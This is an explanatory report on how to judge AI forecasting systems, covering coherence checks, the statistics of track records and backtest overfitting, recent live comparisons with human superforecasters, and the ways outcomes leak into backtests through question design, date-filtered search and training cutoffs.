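Potash used log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), to measure the gap between the direct answer and the one implied by the other answers. A gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points near 50%. The average gap was 0.08 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.12 for Claude Opus 5.5, or less than 2 percentage points for each. It was 0.15 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, 0.21 for Grok 4.7, 0.26 for both Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, and 0.37 for Claude Haiku 5.5.

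He also asked some questions in three wordings to separate noise from lasting inconsistency. GLM and Gemini had the same average gap, but GLM's mostly changed with the wording, while much of Gemini's stayed the same across wordings. Averaging several answers should therefore help GLM more than Gemini.

All seven models did well on simple problems when the prompt stated every number, with average gaps of at most 0.055. The gaps were much larger when the prompt used phrases like "almost always correct" and the event depended on several linked claims, reaching 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku. The models also passed a simpler check, that the probabilities of all the possible explanations should sum to 1. Their median error was at most 0.02, although they gave each probability in a separate call. So asking for probabilities separately doesn't seem to cause large errors by itself when all the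 evidence is in the prompt.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, study the effect of asking questions together. They take ForecastBench questions, such as whether a Spider-Man film will score at least 95% on the review site Rotten Tomatoes, ask for the probabilities of related events, and check the answers for a Dutch book. They do this once with a separate chat for each event and once with all the events in one chat. They point out that coherence within one chat is the weaker property. A model could have it and still give contradictory answers to two people who ask related questions in separate chats.

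Their wider experiments test how models revise probabilities as evidence arrives, in games of 20 Questions and in an invented world of protein experiments. Models without reasoning generally broke Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Modern reasoning models computed the exact answer when the experimenters supplied the starting probabilities and the problem had an exact solution. On problems without an exact solution, models that could also run code came close to the correct answer. More reasoning does not always make answers more coherent. Potash found that DeepSeek V4-Pro was less coherent than GPT-6.1 Sol, although it used about 16,900 reasoning tokens (word fragments) per answer and GPT-6.1 Sol used about 400. Rewordings that led a model to reason for longer also did not make its answers more coherent.

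### What a pass and a failure say

We can use Yang and colleagues' published scores to estimate roughly how strongly passing an easy check indicates that a model is reliable. Suppose a model counts as reliable if its Brier score on their questions was better than 0.20, and passes if it scored at least 0.98 for ordering nested outcomes. Nine of the 14 reliable models pass, as do four of the seven unreliable ones. The likelihood ratio for a pass is therefore about 1.1, so passing is almost no evidence of reliability. But the ratio would be 3.5 with a pass mark of 0.99 and about 0.8 with 0.97. Because the result depends so heavily on the pass mark, 21 models are too few to settle the question.

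The check on exclusive outcomes is even less informative because every model passes it. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest score, 0.996, but its Brier score was 0.303, worse than it would have got by answering 50% every time.

Passing a coherence check should be stronger evidence of accuracy if the questions are separate and include conditional probabilities. The conditional rule had the strongest link to accuracy in Paleka and colleagues' data, but the models in that study are two years old. Yuan and colleagues' results show that a current model can produce perfectly coherent numbers on request while becoming less accurate. A pass is therefore better evidence when the prompt did not indicate that the answers had to fit together.

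Coherence failures are more informative, especially about individual answers. Within each of Potash's seven models, larger gaps went with larger errors in the direct answer (rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62). Answers with a gap above 0.5 had 2.2 to 4.8 times the average error of answers with a gap of at most 0.1, although the two most coherent models had only six of these large gaps combined. Part of this relationship is arithmetic, since two estimates that are far apart cannot both be close to the truth.

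The link between coherence and accuracy may be weaker for real forecasts. Anyone with the underlying numbers can calculate the answers to Potash's questions. But a forecaster who misunderstands how recessions start may give answers that are perfectly consistent with each other and all wrong in the same direction.

Sometimes a failure shows what the model did wrong. In another of Potash's questions, a laboratory has charged 300 batteries, some slowly and others quickly. The production line that made a battery affected both how the technicians charged it and whether it lasted. When Potash asked how likely a battery would be to last if the laboratory charged it slowly whichever line it came from, DeepSeek V4-Pro answered 67%. That is the share of slowly charged batteries that lasted, so it ignores the confounding by production line. The model's separate answers about each production line were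 all correct and imply the true figure, 60.5%.

Whether the implied answer is more accurate depends on the model. When the two answers differed by more than 0.5, the implied answer was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini but only 28% of the time for Haiku. A large gap is a reason to trust both numbers less, and deciding which one to prefer requires a record of how that model has done on questions with known answers.

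## What a record on past questions shows

A record compares a forecaster's answers with what happened, while a coherence check compares them with each other. In a live record, the forecaster gave every probability before anyone knew the outcome. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) calls this the gold standard, but a live record can take months or years to build, so developers rely mostly on backtests.

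A backtest is better evidence if the developer stated the model, prompt and search tools in advance and didn't change them, because there is only one result to report. Often the developer can still adjust the system. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes firms that wipe a bot's memory, change its instructions and run it on the same questions as often as they like. This is a sensible way to build a bot, but the final score partly measures how well the developer fitted the bot to those questions. Leakage, which the next section covers, can affect both kinds of backtest.

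*AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports results statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The system's Brier score was 0.108, and the superforecasters' was 0.111. *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of tests by Metaculus and others, notes that this comparison was a backtest on two sets of ForecastBench questions that had already resolved. The study's live test covered 64 questions in August 2025 and compared the system only with market prices.

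When people trust a forecaster because of its record, they usually reason that it beat some standard on past questions, so it will probably do the same on new ones. This reasoning depends on four premises: there were enough past questions to rule out luck, nobody picked the forecaster because of its score on them, the new questions resemble the old ones, and the system is the same one that earned the record.

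### How many questions are enough

Suppose two forecasters answer the same questions, and one has a Brier score that is better by 0.01 in the long run. This is a meaningful gap. Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* equates 0.017 points with about a year of AI progress. But the difference between the two scores varies a lot from question to question. If its standard deviation is 0.15, the average over n independent questions has a standard error of 0.15/√n. A measured gap of 0.01 clears a 95% interval when

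1.96 × 0.15/√n < 0.01, or n > 864.

Even a test with 864 questions would detect the gap only about half the time, because luck is as likely to shrink the measured gap as to enlarge it. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 1,760 questions.

Linked questions provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. A forecaster that is wrong about who will win an election will probably also be wrong about the next finance minister and the next budget. If questions come in groups of m, and the correlation between score differences within a group is ρ, then n questions provide about as much evidence as n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.3, 864 questions are equivalent to only about 234 independent ones. Yang and colleagues' Prophet Arena data contain 72,136 yes-or-no markets but only 1,367 events, since a single event can have many markets,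 such as one for each team in a basketball championship. They sensibly averaged the scores within each event first.

Rare catastrophes leave almost no record for judging forecasters. Suppose one forecaster gives nuclear war a 1% chance each year and another gives it 0.1%. A century without nuclear war multiplies the odds in favour of the second forecaster by (0.999/0.99)¹⁰⁰, or about 2.5, which is weak evidence for choosing between forecasts that differ by a factor of ten.

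### The best of many attempts

If a developer tries 100 worthless methods and reports the one with the best score, that method will look about 2.5 standard deviations better than it is, assuming the methods' scores are independent and normally distributed. A single worthless method would look that good less than 1% of the time.

David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado proposed a correction for this in 2014, for investors who pick trading strategies by backtest. They measure a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, which is its average return above that of a safe asset, divided by the standard deviation of those returns. Instead of asking whether the winner's ratio is above zero, they ask whether it is above what the best of N worthless strategies would be expected to reach. That hurdle is approximately

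σ[(1 − γ)Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γΦ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))],

where σ is the standard deviation of the ratios across the strategies tried, Φ⁻¹(x) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability x, γ is about 0.577 and e is about 2.718. For 100 strategies the bracket comes to 2.53. The full correction also allows for the length of the record and for lopsided or extreme returns, which make a short record less reliable.

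The same reasoning applies to forecasters. Suppose a new version of a bot improves the Brier score by 0.02 over 400 questions. With the same standard deviation as before, the standard error is 0.0075, so the improvement of 2.7 standard errors looks convincing. But if this version is the best of 100, the hurdle is 2.53 × 0.0075 = 0.019, and the improvement barely exceeds it.

N is hard to know because developers seldom report how many versions they discarded, and a hundred small variants of one prompt are not a hundred independent attempts. With two co-authors, Bailey and López de Prado also devised a test that uses the scores of every version tried. An analyst splits the past questions into, say, 16 blocks, finds the best version on eight of them, and checks how it ranks on the other eight. The analyst repeats this for all 12,870 ways of choosing the eight blocks. The estimated probability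 of backtest overfitting is the share of these choices in which the best version ranks in the bottom half on the remaining blocks. It should be near zero if one version really is better, and around a half if they are all equally good.

Metaculus optimised a prompt for GPT-4.1 that beat the ordinary prompt when both were scored against the forecasts of its human community. In a live tournament in autumn 2025, the optimised prompt did worse, averaging 2.76 points per question over about 350 questions, compared with 4.71 for the ordinary one (higher is better). *AI Forecasting in 2026* says there are many possible reasons, none of them tested. It also lists several developers whose bots did well both in backtests and live, but a list of successes doesn't show how often a good backtest fails to carry over. Bot makers who never ran backtests have stayed competitive too.

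Selection also happens unintentionally, because people hear about winners. Hindustan Times reports that a developer at the forecasting start-up Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, the sixth-best return in that market's history. If every price were fair, no betting strategy would have more than about a 1 in 55,000 chance of doing this (35/1,940,000). Kalshi has so many traders that a few such fortunes could be luck. But far fewer people bet with the help of an AI forecaster, so luck is probably not the whole explanation.

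The simplest remedy is to choose the winner on some questions and score it on others.

### When the new questions differ from the old

Forecasters get less accurate as they look further ahead, some faster than others. Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues in which superforecasters distinguished events that would happen from those that would not as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. The ranking of forecasters can also change with the time left. In Yang and colleagues' data, several AI models were more accurate than the market price well before an event resolved, but the market was more accurate near the end because its price reflected breaking news sooner.

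There is very little evidence on forecasts made decades ahead. Philip Tetlock and co-authors scored 5-, 10- and 25-year forecasts made in 1988 and 1997. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster with the horizon for borders, where specialists had no advantage at short range. This suggests that a good short-range record has some value for judging longer forecasts. However, the researchers chose variables that change slowly, and, as Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* notes, they studied only human forecasters.

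Forecasters who disagree about the long range sometimes have equally good records on short-range questions. In a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, the median superforecaster put the probability of human extinction by 2100 at 1%, and the median subject expert put it at 6%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored both groups on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found them about equally accurate overall.

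A good record on most topics may also fail to carry over to a particular one. According to Astral Codex Ten, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, for example, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem (one of several famous prize problems in mathematics) within the year. Some experts see these underestimates as one large mistake counted many times, since AI capabilities tend to rise together. Others suspect that the usual method of starting from historical frequencies fails for AI.

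The world can also change because somebody acts. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that relationships estimated under one policy may fail under another, because people adapt to the policy. Suppose that in past data, unemployment fell whenever inflation rose, because firms mistook a general rise in prices for higher demand for their own products and hired more workers. If a government then raises inflation on purpose, firms learn to expect it and stop hiring extra workers. A model that had an excellent record until then will wrongly predict that unemployment will fall.

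A forecast can change the outcome it predicts, as when an epidemic warning keeps people at home. A model's record from years when nobody acted on its warnings is then a poor guide to how accurate it will be once people do. Xu and colleagues list this feedback among the unsolved problems in research on AI forecasters. Forecasting tournaments hardly test it, since few people act on the forecasts.

Finally, the system making a new forecast may differ from the one that produced the record. Developers keep improving their bots, and Metaculus lets entrants change theirs during a tournament. Leaving a system unchanged doesn't solve the problem, because its knowledge goes out of date. *AI Forecasting in 2026* cites a backtest in which accuracy on true-or-false questions fell by 21.5% over four years as the models' training data aged. Giving the models access to news articles reduced the loss but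 did not eliminate it.

### How accurate AI forecasters are now

Metaculus runs the most careful live comparison with strong human forecasters. Its *FutureEval Spring Results* compares bots with a team of ten of its best forecasters ("Pros") on 99 questions that both answered between January and April 2026. The questions ranged from company deliveries to geopolitics and resolved by May. Metaculus picked the ten bots for the opposing team by their scores on other questions, which avoids the selection problem. It mostly used each team's median forecast. The Pros had three days for each question and could discuss it.

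The score for a yes-or-no question is 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the Pros, respectively, gave to the actual outcome. A negative score means that the Pros did better.

| Tournament | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
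| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| January–April 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |

If the Pros gave 60% to something that happened, the bots would score −20 by giving it 49% and −1.25 by giving it 59.3%. The bots have clearly improved, but 99 questions are too few to tell whether they have caught up. The width of the last interval implies that scores on single questions had a standard deviation of about 18 points, so if the true gap were 1.25, about 800 questions would be needed for a 95% interval to exclude zero. The bots did better than the Pros on questions with numerical answers and worse on the others, although these subsets are small. Individually, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot.

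The Forecasting Research Institute compares AI systems with superforecasters on ForecastBench, where half of the questions come from datasets and half from prediction markets and similar sites. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, which the institute published in July 2026, ranks a system from Cassi AI first among the AI entries. The p-value for a difference between this system and the superforecasters was 0.41, and the p-values for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. These results are consistent with equal accuracy but do not establish it. Cassi's system was also the first AI from a named team to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

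The human data in this comparison are limited. The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, and the newest models have answered none of the same questions, so the institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are essential to how they normally forecast. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the result, but the institute itself acknowledges that its comparison grows less reliable with time and plans a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

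*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench's public data, compares 527 entries with the market price on the day their forecasts were due, rather than the price ten days older that came with the questions. Of these entries, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market, and none was significantly more accurate after correcting for the 527 tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to a significant lead, with Brier scores better than the market's by 0.022 and 0.017, though only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved. Both leads are significant if tested alone, and Dominus argues that testing them alone is fair because other people had already singled out these two. But about 90 entries were not clearly worse than the market, and if none of them had a real advantage, luck alone would put about two of them ahead by that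 much.

Other comparisons with betting markets give similar results. On Prophet Arena's events up to October 2025, GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.184 and the market had 0.187, each give or take 0.006. The models were given the market prices, and 76% of the events were sports. A dollar bet on each of GPT-5's preferred outcomes returned 94 cents on average. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding and Guo, 2026) reports a live test of four newer AI agents on all 104 matches. None had a better Brier score than the betting market. The agents' betting returns ranged from −18% to +10%, even though all four rated the same result most likely in 92% of matches. With so few matches, luck could account for much of that range.

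An AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time on 5 September 2026, and other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The winner's developer says he spent less than 150 hours on it. The human entrants were not necessarily the best in the world, and singling out the top entrant among hundreds can overstate its skill. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches.

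These tests cover short horizons. The Metaculus questions resolved within about four months, and Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* observed in April 2026 that the ForecastBench questions resolved so far were mostly those with the shortest horizons. The tests also focus on topics with clear published answers, such as prices, elections and sports results. Good Judgment says its clients more often ask about new kinds of geopolitical crisis and emerging risks with little data behind them. The tests also include few conditional questions. When the Forecasting Research Institute tried such questions on AI systems about a year ago, the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions.

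Waiting will fill some of these gaps, but it helps less with long-range forecasts. By the time anyone can score a ten-year forecast made today, the system that made it will probably have been replaced many times.

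## How outcomes leak into backtests of AI forecasters

A backtest is fair only if the forecaster has no information from after the date it is supposed to be forecasting from. Leakage occurs when information about the outcome reaches it anyway. Most obviously, a model trained on text up to 2025 may reproduce the result of a 2024 election from its training data instead of forecasting it. Search engines and the choice of questions can also reveal answers. Paleka and colleagues found examples of all three kinds of leakage in published tests, which they describe in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*.

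### Questions that give away their answers

Suppose somebody asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A forecaster given this question in a 2025 backtest can infer that the answer is "no" without knowing anything about her health. The backtest includes only questions that have resolved, and a "yes" could not have resolved before 2026, when she would have turned 100.

Paleka and colleagues looked for questions like this in existing datasets. One dataset contained questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, including whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. A "no" could not have been confirmed until 2036, so the answer had to be "yes". At least 3.8% of that dataset had resolved early in this way. In another dataset, whose questions had all resolved by August 2024, at least 10% were trivial for a similar reason. If a forecaster scores 0 instead of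 0.20 on a tenth of the questions, its average Brier score improves by 0.02, which is more than the Forecasting Research Institute's estimate of a year of AI progress. The remedy is to include a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

Some developers have a language model write the questions from news articles after the outcomes are known. News mostly reports things that happened, so the answers are more often "yes", and the questions can contain details that nobody would have thought to ask about beforehand. For example, one question was whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the questions in that dataset are too specific in this way, although they admit that this is a subjective judgment.

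They also tested whether a question's wording alone could predict its answer by training DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, on the question text, using data with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers. It was right more than 80% of the time on the news dataset, compared with 55% on questions from Metaculus and 59% on those from Manifold. It had no access to the outcomes, so it was presumably using clues in the phrasing. Adding near-copies of the questions with the opposite answer helps somewhat. The earlier study of coherence did this with its news questions, but many of them were still too specific.

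### Search engines with hindsight

Many AI forecasters search the web. In backtests, developers often limit the search to pages from before the forecast date, but this doesn't work well because a page with an early date can contain later information. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, which won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and limited the results to January to September of that year. The search returned a page dated January that highlighted the prize.

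El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured how often date-filtered searches return later information in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*. They collected about 100 pages for each of 393 resolved Metaculus questions, using Google's date filter to exclude anything from after the question opened. A language model graded the pages for leaks. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after that date, and for 41% at least one page revealed the answer. With DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%. The model's grades exactly matched human grades on 76% of a sample of 134 pages, and most disagreements were small.

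Later information got through in several ways. A 2017 database of missile launches had been updated with launches through 2023. A 2016 article contained no later information itself, but a list of related stories beside it mentioned a North Korean missile launch in December 2023. Another page listed its last update as 2020 but mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023. A page can also reveal an answer by omission. A CNN timeline of conflict between the US and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, so there was almost certainly no war by 2024.

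To measure how leaks affect accuracy, El Lahib and colleagues tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on 93 questions for which at least one page revealed the answer. Its Brier score improved from 0.242 with only clean pages, about the same as without any search, to 0.108 with only the pages that leaked major information. The effect on a whole backtest would be smaller, because these questions had the worst leaks and a real forecaster would see the leaky pages mixed with dozens of clean ones.

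Ranking is harder to fix, because it can reflect later events even when every page in the results is old. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and excluded everything after December 2018, the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only during the pandemic. They can't prove that later events influenced the ranking, but it seems likely, since Google uses its current ranking software even when a search is limited to older pages.

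Deleting pages that contain later information can also bias a backtest. If the original version of a page pointed to the wrong outcome, deleting the updated version removes a misleading source that the forecaster would have read at the time. Using copies of pages saved before the outcome avoids this problem, but if today's search engine chooses among those copies, its ranking can still leak information about the outcome.

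### Training cutoffs that are not firm

Developers can prevent models from recalling outcomes by using only questions that resolved after the training cutoff, provided the cutoff is accurate. Companies publish cutoffs to warn users that a model's knowledge may be out of date, and they don't guarantee that the training data contains nothing more recent. The cutoff may apply only to the main training text, not to data on users' preferences that the company collected later.

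A version of GPT-4o from August 2024 had a stated cutoff of October 2023. Its answer was that it had no knowledge of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When Paleka and colleagues told the model that its cutoff was November 2023, its answer correctly gave 15 November as the date the two had met. The official announcement came on 8 November, but newspapers were already discussing a visit in October, so the date may have been a guess. A model's release date is a safer limit than its stated cutoff, because developers rarely change a model's weights after release. However, they can still add recent facts to the standing instructions that the model receives with every question. Using the release date also leaves fewer test questions, with shorter horizons.

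Another approach is to tell the model to ignore everything it learned after a certain date. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) found that such instructions have some effect but clear limits. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested them on forecasting questions and found that models kept an advantage on events from before their training cutoff, even when their written reasoning appeared to respect the date. Methods that check the reasoning can therefore miss leaks. For example, *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) splits a model's explanation into separate claims and checks when each became known, so it won't catch a memory that affects the probability but doesn't appear in the explanation.

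A more direct test is to ask for the outcome without supplying any evidence. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) gives a model only a company's name, its ticker symbol and a date, and asks whether the outcome was "up", "down" or "unknown". Since the model has no news to reason from, an answer of "up" or "down" suggests that it memorized the outcome. This helps to find leakage, but deciding how far to trust a backtest also requires knowing how much the leakage improved the score.

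### Recency looks like leakage

Auditors usually look for leakage by comparing a model's scores on questions from before and after its cutoff. If it does much better on the earlier ones, they suspect that it remembers the answers. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this comparison can't distinguish leakage from recency, which is legitimate knowledge that helps more with questions close to the cutoff. For example, a model with a December 2025 cutoff knows who was in government that month, and this helps it forecast January 2026 more than July 2026, even though it has no memory of either. A backtest score combines skill, which the test is meant to measure, with leakage and recency.

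Let m(x, g) be a model's average Brier score on questions of difficulty x that resolve g days after its cutoff, with g negative for earlier questions. Let m₀(x, g) be the score it would have had using only legitimate information, and let L(x, g) be the improvement from leakage. Then

m(x, g) = m₀(x, g) − L(x, g), with L ≥ 0 before the cutoff and L = 0 after it.

The inflation of the backtest is the average improvement on questions from before the cutoff:

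B = E[m₀ − m | g < 0].

The backtest measures m but not m₀. Before the cutoff, the same forecasts and outcomes are consistent with any m₀ between m and 1, the worst possible Brier score. So without further assumptions, B could be anything from 0 to E[1 − m | g < 0]. Adding more questions would make the estimate of m more precise but would not narrow this range.

If a model averages 0.15 on questions from before its cutoff, leakage could have improved its score by anywhere from 0 to 0.85. The upper end is implausible, because without leakage the model would have to be certain and wrong every time. Even if we assume that its score without leakage would be no worse than 0.25, which it could get by always answering 50%, the range is still 0 to 0.10. Equal scores before and after the cutoff don't rule out leakage, because the model might have done worse on the earlier questions without it.

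Zhang and Stadie demonstrated the problem on five leading models, using only ForecastBench questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's stated cutoff, so none of the models should have been able to memorise the outcomes. They split each model's questions into an earlier and a later half and compared its Brier scores on the two, measured relative to a human crowd's forecast. GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 all did significantly better on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061. An auditor using the standard comparison would have wrongly concluded that all four results were affected by leakage.

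The fifth model, MiniMax-M3, had the latest cutoff, so its test period was the shortest, and its gap was only 0.017. When Zhang and Stadie restricted all five models to that period, every gap was 0.017 or less and none was significant. This supports their explanation that longer periods produce larger gaps because the model's knowledge has more time to become outdated. The result isn't conclusive, because the shorter period has fewer questions and the 95% intervals still include gaps of 0.04.

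### A little memory goes a long way

A model doesn't have to remember an outcome perfectly to benefit from it. Suppose its honest forecast is h, the outcome is Y (1 or 0), and a partial memory pulls the forecast a fraction w of the way towards the outcome:

p = (1 − w)h + wY.

The remaining error is p − Y = (1 − w)(h − Y), so the Brier score falls from (h − Y)² to (1 − w)²(h − Y)². The improvement is

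(h − Y)² − (1 − w)²(h − Y)² = w(2 − w)(h − Y)².

With w = 0.5, the forecast moves halfway to the outcome, and the factor w(2 − w) is 0.75, so the forecaster gets three quarters of the gain from perfect memory. For example, if the honest forecast is 30% and the event happens, moving halfway raises the forecast to 65% and lowers the score from 0.49 to about 0.12. Even w = 0.3 removes 51% of the error.

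The improvement is also proportional to the honest error, so leakage matters most when the honest forecast was far from the outcome. If the honest forecast was 90% and the event happened, perfect memory improves the score by only 0.01. Leakage therefore helps bad forecasters more than good ones. If w is 0.5 on every question, a forecaster with an honest average score of 0.20 scores 0.05, and so beats a forecaster that scores 0.10 without leakage.

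Zhang and Stadie tested the formula by creating leakage deliberately. They gave two copies of a Qwen3.5 model extra training on text that included news-style documents covering 988 forecasting questions. Both copies saw the same text, except that the outcomes were removed from one copy's documents. The number of documents per question was chosen at random, from 0 to 64.

With no documents, the two copies had nearly the same Brier score. A single document gave the copy exposed to outcomes an advantage of about 0.01, and 64 documents gave it 0.063. At 64 documents, the advantage ranged from 0.010 on the easiest fifth of questions to 0.128 on the hardest. The formula predicted the general pattern but overestimated the gain on the hardest questions, where the model made less use of the documents, so a single value of w for all questions is too simple. The experiment still confirms that leakage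 improves scores most on questions where forecasts made without it would have been worst.

### Estimating the inflation

Measuring leakage requires some evidence about how the model would have done without it. One source is the cutoff itself. A model's honest accuracy should change gradually from week to week, but its memory of outcomes should stop at the cutoff. If its Brier score suddenly gets worse there, the size of the jump is the leakage just before the cutoff:

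J(x) = lim m(x, g) as g falls to 0 − lim m(x, g) as g rises to 0 = L(x, 0⁻).

This method, called regression discontinuity, assumes that nothing else changes abruptly at that date. It estimates leakage only near the cutoff, and extending the estimate to older questions requires a further assumption about how accuracy without leakage changes over time. The jump can be too small if the training text contains few reports of the most recent outcomes. In the experiment with two copies, it was too large, at 0.052 compared with a true average inflation of 0.024 on the questions with added documents. One reason is that 83% of the outcomes in those documents were "no", which shifted the model's forecasts towards "no" on later questions too and made them worse.

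The other source of evidence is a control model whose training ended before any of the test questions resolved. If the control's Brier score gets worse by 0.04 from the earlier period to the later one, and the audited model's gets worse by 0.06, the estimated inflation, B, is 0.02. The formula is B = Δ − Δ₀, where Δ is the audited model's change and Δ₀ is the control's. An auditor can add B to the measured Brier score to get an adjusted one. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the two models' scores would have changed by the same amount without leakage, even if one model is more accurate than the other. A control that is too weak to benefit from recency will make leakage look larger than it is. When Zhang and Stadie replaced GPT-5 with the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo as the control for Qwen3.5, the estimate rose from 0.020 to 0.055, though neither estimate was significant.

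They also tried a probe that can detect leakage but not measure it. It asks each question in several wordings, averages the answers, and tests whether the average forecast p is correlated with the remaining error, Y − p. For a calibrated forecaster, the two are uncorrelated. If memory has pulled the forecasts only part of the way to the outcomes, they are too cautious, so events with high forecasts happen more often than predicted. Under some simplifying assumptions, the covariance is w(1 − w) times the average of c(1 − c), where w is the weight of the remembered outcome in the model's forecast and c is the crowd's forecast. It is therefore zero both when there is no leakage and when leakage is complete. The probe also assumes that forecasts made without leakage are calibrated, but language models tend to be overconfident, which hides the signal. Correcting for this worked in the experiment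 with planted leakage, but on real questions the result depended on the method of correction.

Zhang and Stadie then applied the two estimation methods to current models. With GPT-5 as the control, none of five models showed significant leakage. MiniMax-M3, for example, scored 0.039 better before July 2025 than after, but GPT-5 showed almost exactly the same difference even though none of the outcomes were in its training data. However, at least two of the five models, MiniMax-M3 and Qwen3.5, continued training past July 2025, so this comparison would miss leakage that affected both periods equally. A separate test for jumps in four models' performance at their own cutoffs also found nothing significant.

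These results don't rule out leakage. The smallest inflation the tests could reliably detect ranged from 0.046 to 0.111, depending on the model, and much smaller differences matter when comparing forecasters.

Zhang and Stadie did find a jump in one test, which compared GPT-5.5 with forecasts that two related models, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5.1, had made before the questions resolved. Those earlier forecasts can't contain leakage. GPT-5.5's advantage over them fell by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff, with a 95% interval of 0.057 to 0.124. This is fairly good evidence of leakage, but it relies on only 60 questions from before the cutoff. The test also showed a significant jump of 0.030 in April 2026, when there was no cutoff, so some of its positive results are false.

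### Models trained only on older text

If a model's training text ends in 2015, it can't have learned from that text what happened in 2016. For *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve models from scratch, one with a cutoff in each year from 2013 to 2024. They selected web pages by the date a crawler saved them, which avoids including later changes to the pages. Ordinary instruction-following examples could also leak later information, since people or recent models write them. So Yan and colleagues had a language model build each year's examples from that year's pages, using only words from the source page and a list of connecting words. A recent model chose which pages to use, so its choices could still introduce a little hindsight.

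Yan and colleagues tested the models on 61,290 news headlines about companies from 2014 to 2024. Each model labelled a headline good, bad or neutral for the share price, and a simulated portfolio bought the shares with good news and bet against those with bad news. The portfolio's Sharpe ratio was 3.20 when each year's headlines were labelled by the model from the year before, and 3.65 when the 2024 model labelled all of them. The 2024 model also did slightly better on general language tests, so leakage may not explain all of the difference. But the part of its labels that differed from the earlier models' labels significantly predicted returns, as we would expect from leakage.

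Other developers have chosen earlier cutoffs. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) describes a model whose training text stops in 1999, which leaves more than two decades of events to test it on. *NoLBERT* (2025) describes one trained only on text from 1976 to 1995, partly to avoid mixing older and newer meanings of phrases such as "running a program".

The main drawback is that these models are weak. The DatedGPT models have 1.3 billion parameters, and the ones with published results score between 23% and 24% on the MMLU exam, where guessing would score 25%. Researchers can use them to show that leakage inflates a particular kind of backtest, but not to measure how much it inflated the score of a far more capable model. Training a leading model again for every past year would make that measurement possible, but it would be enormously expensive.

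### What a backtest report should disclose

To judge a backtest, a reader needs to know who wrote the questions and when, and whether every possible answer could have resolved by the date of the test. The report should identify the exact model version, its stated cutoff, its release date and any standing instructions. If the forecaster searched the web, the report should say whether it saw saved or live pages, what software ranked them, and how many leaks a manual check of a sample found. The report should include these details as well as the numbers of questions and discarded versions, because outcomes can still leak into a large and honestly selected test.

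Developers should report scores on questions that resolved after the model's release separately from the rest. For earlier questions, Zhang and Stadie recommend reporting an estimate of score inflation with its confidence interval and the assumption behind it. Developers should correct the overall score only if the estimate covers the whole period before the cutoff. Otherwise, they should report any jump at the cutoff without correcting for it. If the cutoff is uncertain, they should show how the estimate changes with other dates.

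A report that finds no leakage should also state the smallest effect its test could reliably detect. Suppose a forecaster has a Brier score of 0.15 in a backtest, and a test that can reliably detect whether leakage lowered the score by 0.05 finds nothing. The score without leakage could still easily be 0.18, which might be worse than that of the human forecasters it was reported to beat.

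## What an audit of data, code and assumptions can establish

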